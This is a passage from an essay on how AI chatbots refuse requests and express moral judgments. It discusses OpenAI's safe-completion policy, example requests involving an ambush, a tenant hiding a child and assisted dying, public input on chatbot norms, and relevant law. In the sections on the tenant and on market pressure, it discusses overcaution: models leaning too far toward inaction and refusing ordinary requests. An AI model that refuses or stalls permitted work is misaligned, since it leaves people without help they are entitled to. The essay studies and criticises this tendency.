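OpenAI introduced another policy, *safe completion*, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under the older approach, a model judged whether a request was harmful and then either answered or refused. Safe completion applies that judgment to the reply instead. Training penalizes replies that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for serious violations, and rewards safe replies according to how helpful they are. A refusal that offers a good alternative also counts as helpful.

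Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite the powder in a firework could be a hobbyist or a bomb-maker. A model trained only to comply or refuse has to classify the person as one or the other, and a mistake either insults the hobbyist or helps the bomb-maker. A model trained to give safe completions can explain the general principle, leave out the exact figures and suggest consulting the manufacturer, all without judging the person.

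This should reduce the number of people who hear an undeserved moral objection, but it also reduces the number who hear a deserved one. The training rewards don't measure whether users learn that anything was wrong. If the reply hides what it leaves out, the user may take it as approval. The model can address this by saying that it is leaving something out and briefly explaining why, which fits OpenAI's own value of being honest and transparent about what the model does.

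Safe completion changes little for requests to write fake reviews. A review by an invented customer can't be made partly honest, so the safest helpful reply is still to refuse and offer to draft a note to real customers.

### Three harder requests

The café owner's request is fairly easy because her plan is clearly deceptive and the harm is limited. Three other requests can be compared with hers. A man wants help planning to ambush and beat up his sister's former boyfriend. A tenant wants to hide her young son from a landlord who doesn't accept families. A voter asks whether assisted dying is wrong, because her country is about to hold a referendum on it.

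| Policy | The ambush | The hidden child | Assisted dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support shared norms | Refuse and call it wrong | Unclear, since people disapprove of both lying and excluding children | No shared norm to support |
| Take no side | Refuse, but give no moral verdict | Set out the case for and against lying | Set out the main arguments |
| Refuse without judging | Refuse, and respond to his anger | Covers how to refuse, not whether to | Nothing to refuse |
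| Teach people to weigh advice | Little help, as he knows it is wrong | Helps her question a bad refusal | Helps her most |

Every policy that addresses the ambush calls for the chatbot to refuse. A company doesn't need any special moral authority for this, because legislatures and courts have already outlawed assault, and almost everyone agrees with them. The company still has to decide how the chatbot should word the refusal. The man surely knows that assault is wrong, so saying it adds little and might make him angrier. It may be more useful to point out what his arrest would do to his sister and explain how she could get a protection order. This is close to how OpenAI wants its models to treat the angry email, except that here the chatbot also withholds its help.

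The tenant's case depends on whether the landlord had the authority to make the rule. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act forbids most landlords from turning away families with children, with exceptions such as housing for older people. A chatbot that refuses to help her evade the rule, out of deference to the landlord's authority, would be supporting a policy that Congress has probably outlawed. It should tell her that the policy is probably illegal and explain how to file a complaint, which may solve her problem without any lying.

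In a country with no such law, the answer is less clear. The landlord's rule may be lawful but unfair, and she may need somewhere to live next week. A chatbot could decline to write a false statement for her and still say that the rule seems unfair. People who refuse to break a rule often criticize it too, which avoids suggesting that every rule deserves obedience. Mowshowitz reports that the rules users can't override in OpenAI's new Spec put more emphasis on not breaking the law, so models need to distinguish a landlord's policy from a law.

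OpenAI's 2025 version also told models to "default to inaction" when two of its highest-level principles conflicted. That is sensible when acting could cause a catastrophe, but it would be a mistake as a general habit. Doing nothing leaves the tenant without a flat, and models already seem to lean too far towards inaction.

If a law is unjust, voters and courts have the standing to change it, and individuals sometimes break it openly to persuade them. A company has no comparable standing to decide which laws people should obey or to tell them that obeying is right. Its chatbot can decline to help with an illegal act without defending the law.

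Voters have the strongest claim to decide on assisted dying, and the developer has almost none. OpenAI's default is to approach such questions objectively, although a user can ask for one side's case. Newsroom America adds that the model shouldn't adopt a perspective just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. Anthropic asks Claude to be reticent about its own opinions on contested political topics. In the formula, *q* is close to one half for this question, so the public can't expect to gain from a chatbot's influence, however large it is.

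A chatbot that gives a balanced answer about assisted dying still chooses which arguments to put first and which to leave out as too weak. A list of pros and cons may also help a voter but badly serve a woman whose father has asked for help to die. The chatbot could ask her what her father has said and what she is afraid of, to help her think without telling her what to conclude.

### Who should choose the norms?

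Lyu and colleagues describe a paradox in designing moral machines. Developers give models moral principles to restrict what the models do, but those principles may also change the models' users. Lyu and colleagues therefore ask who should decide which principles the models follow.

In March 2026, OpenAI said it didn't want to train its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its models instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers who build products on the models can set narrower ones, and users decide the rest.

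This arrangement reduces the number of moral decisions OpenAI makes, but the company still writes the limits that nobody else can override. It also writes the defaults, which most people probably never change.

Another possible source of legitimacy is the market. OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom partly because it trusts that those who impose "overly restrictive rules" on users will be less competitive. Competition probably protects users from pointless refusals, but it does much less to protect anyone else. Diners who read fake reviews written by a chatbot aren't its customers in that conversation, so they can't punish the company for them. Judging by the votes on Chatbot Arena, users reject most refusals even when the request is harmful. A company that responds only to the market will therefore refuse too little whenever the harm falls on outsiders.

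Companies can also consult the public. Constantin reports that OpenAI has invited people to say where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec. Most who reply will already follow AI closely. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules in response. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result.

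These projects show that public input is practical but limited in what it can settle. A random sample of 1,000 people measures opinion in one country to within about 3 percentage points. If the 1,000 people are split evenly among 20 countries, each country has 50, and the margin for each grows to about 14 points. The Anthropic project also kept only principles that had support across different groups of participants, which is a reasonable way to find shared norms but doesn't resolve the questions that divide people. In each project, the company decided what to do with the answers.

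Cultural differences make these responsibilities harder to meet. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules for ChatGPT, adapting a model to a particular place may override only the weakest level of guidance, unless the law requires more. A uniform policy like this can protect a minority from a hostile local majority, but it also applies one American company's judgments in places where few people helped make them. Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. That is a good aim, but it doesn't settle what Claude should do when there is no acceptable compromise.

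Williams and colleagues recommend designing robots with the communities that will use them, since communities weigh the same risks differently. The relevant community is fairly obvious for a robot in one hospital but not for a chatbot with a billion users, and even within one town a tenant and her landlord want different things from a chatbot. A modest improvement would be for chatbots to report local norms without endorsing them. A true statement such as "Most people here would consider this rude" gives a user useful information about other people's views and leaves her free to disagree with them.

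### What the law requires

A Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited American businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews since 2024. A chatbot that tells an American café owner that faking reviews is wrong is therefore expressing a norm already set in law, not just its developer's opinion. But the rule covers what businesses do, and it doesn't require a chatbot to object or to explain a refusal.

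Laws that address chatbots' influence mostly concern deception. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An open refusal with an honest reason would almost certainly be legal, even if it changed many people's minds. The Act also requires providers to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. California has a similar disclosure rule for companion chatbots, and requires their operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. The protocol requirement is unusual in affecting what someone hears when a chatbot won't help, but it doesn't cover whether the reply may moralise.

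The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act comes closest to creating a duty to study influence on a whole population. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess several large-scale risks, including "harmful manipulation". But signing is voluntary, and the code defines this risk as a *strategic* distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. A gradual, unintended shift probably falls outside that definition.

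Any further duties are still proposals. Letting governments dictate which acts chatbots call wrong would be dangerous, because a government could use that power against its critics. In the United States, such a law would probably also face a First Amendment challenge. Duties to disclose and to test are safer because they don't require officials to choose the moral message.

Disclosure could begin with who is responsible for a refusal. As OpenAI acknowledges, users may not see the instructions that it or another developer has given the model. If the café owner uses a chatbot on a review site, she can't tell whether it refused because of OpenAI, the site or the model's own reading of the situation. She could learn this from a short label. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people are less guarded with language models partly because the models seem to have no motives, so it might help to remind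 people that there is a company with motives behind the model. The disappointing result with warning banners suggests that a label might not reduce the refusal's influence, but she would at least know where to complain.

Testing should cover how refusals affect the people who hear them, as well as how models behave. A developer could survey a few thousand consenting users before and after each new release, publish the results along with the model's refusal rates, and give outside researchers enough data to check them.

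One ethical objection to experiments like the one in 150 towns is that they would vary the moral content of refusals for people who hadn't agreed to take part. Residents deserve at least public notice and a way to opt out. But companies already change how their chatbots refuse, for everyone at once, each time they release a new model, and the experiment would add a comparison group and a survey.
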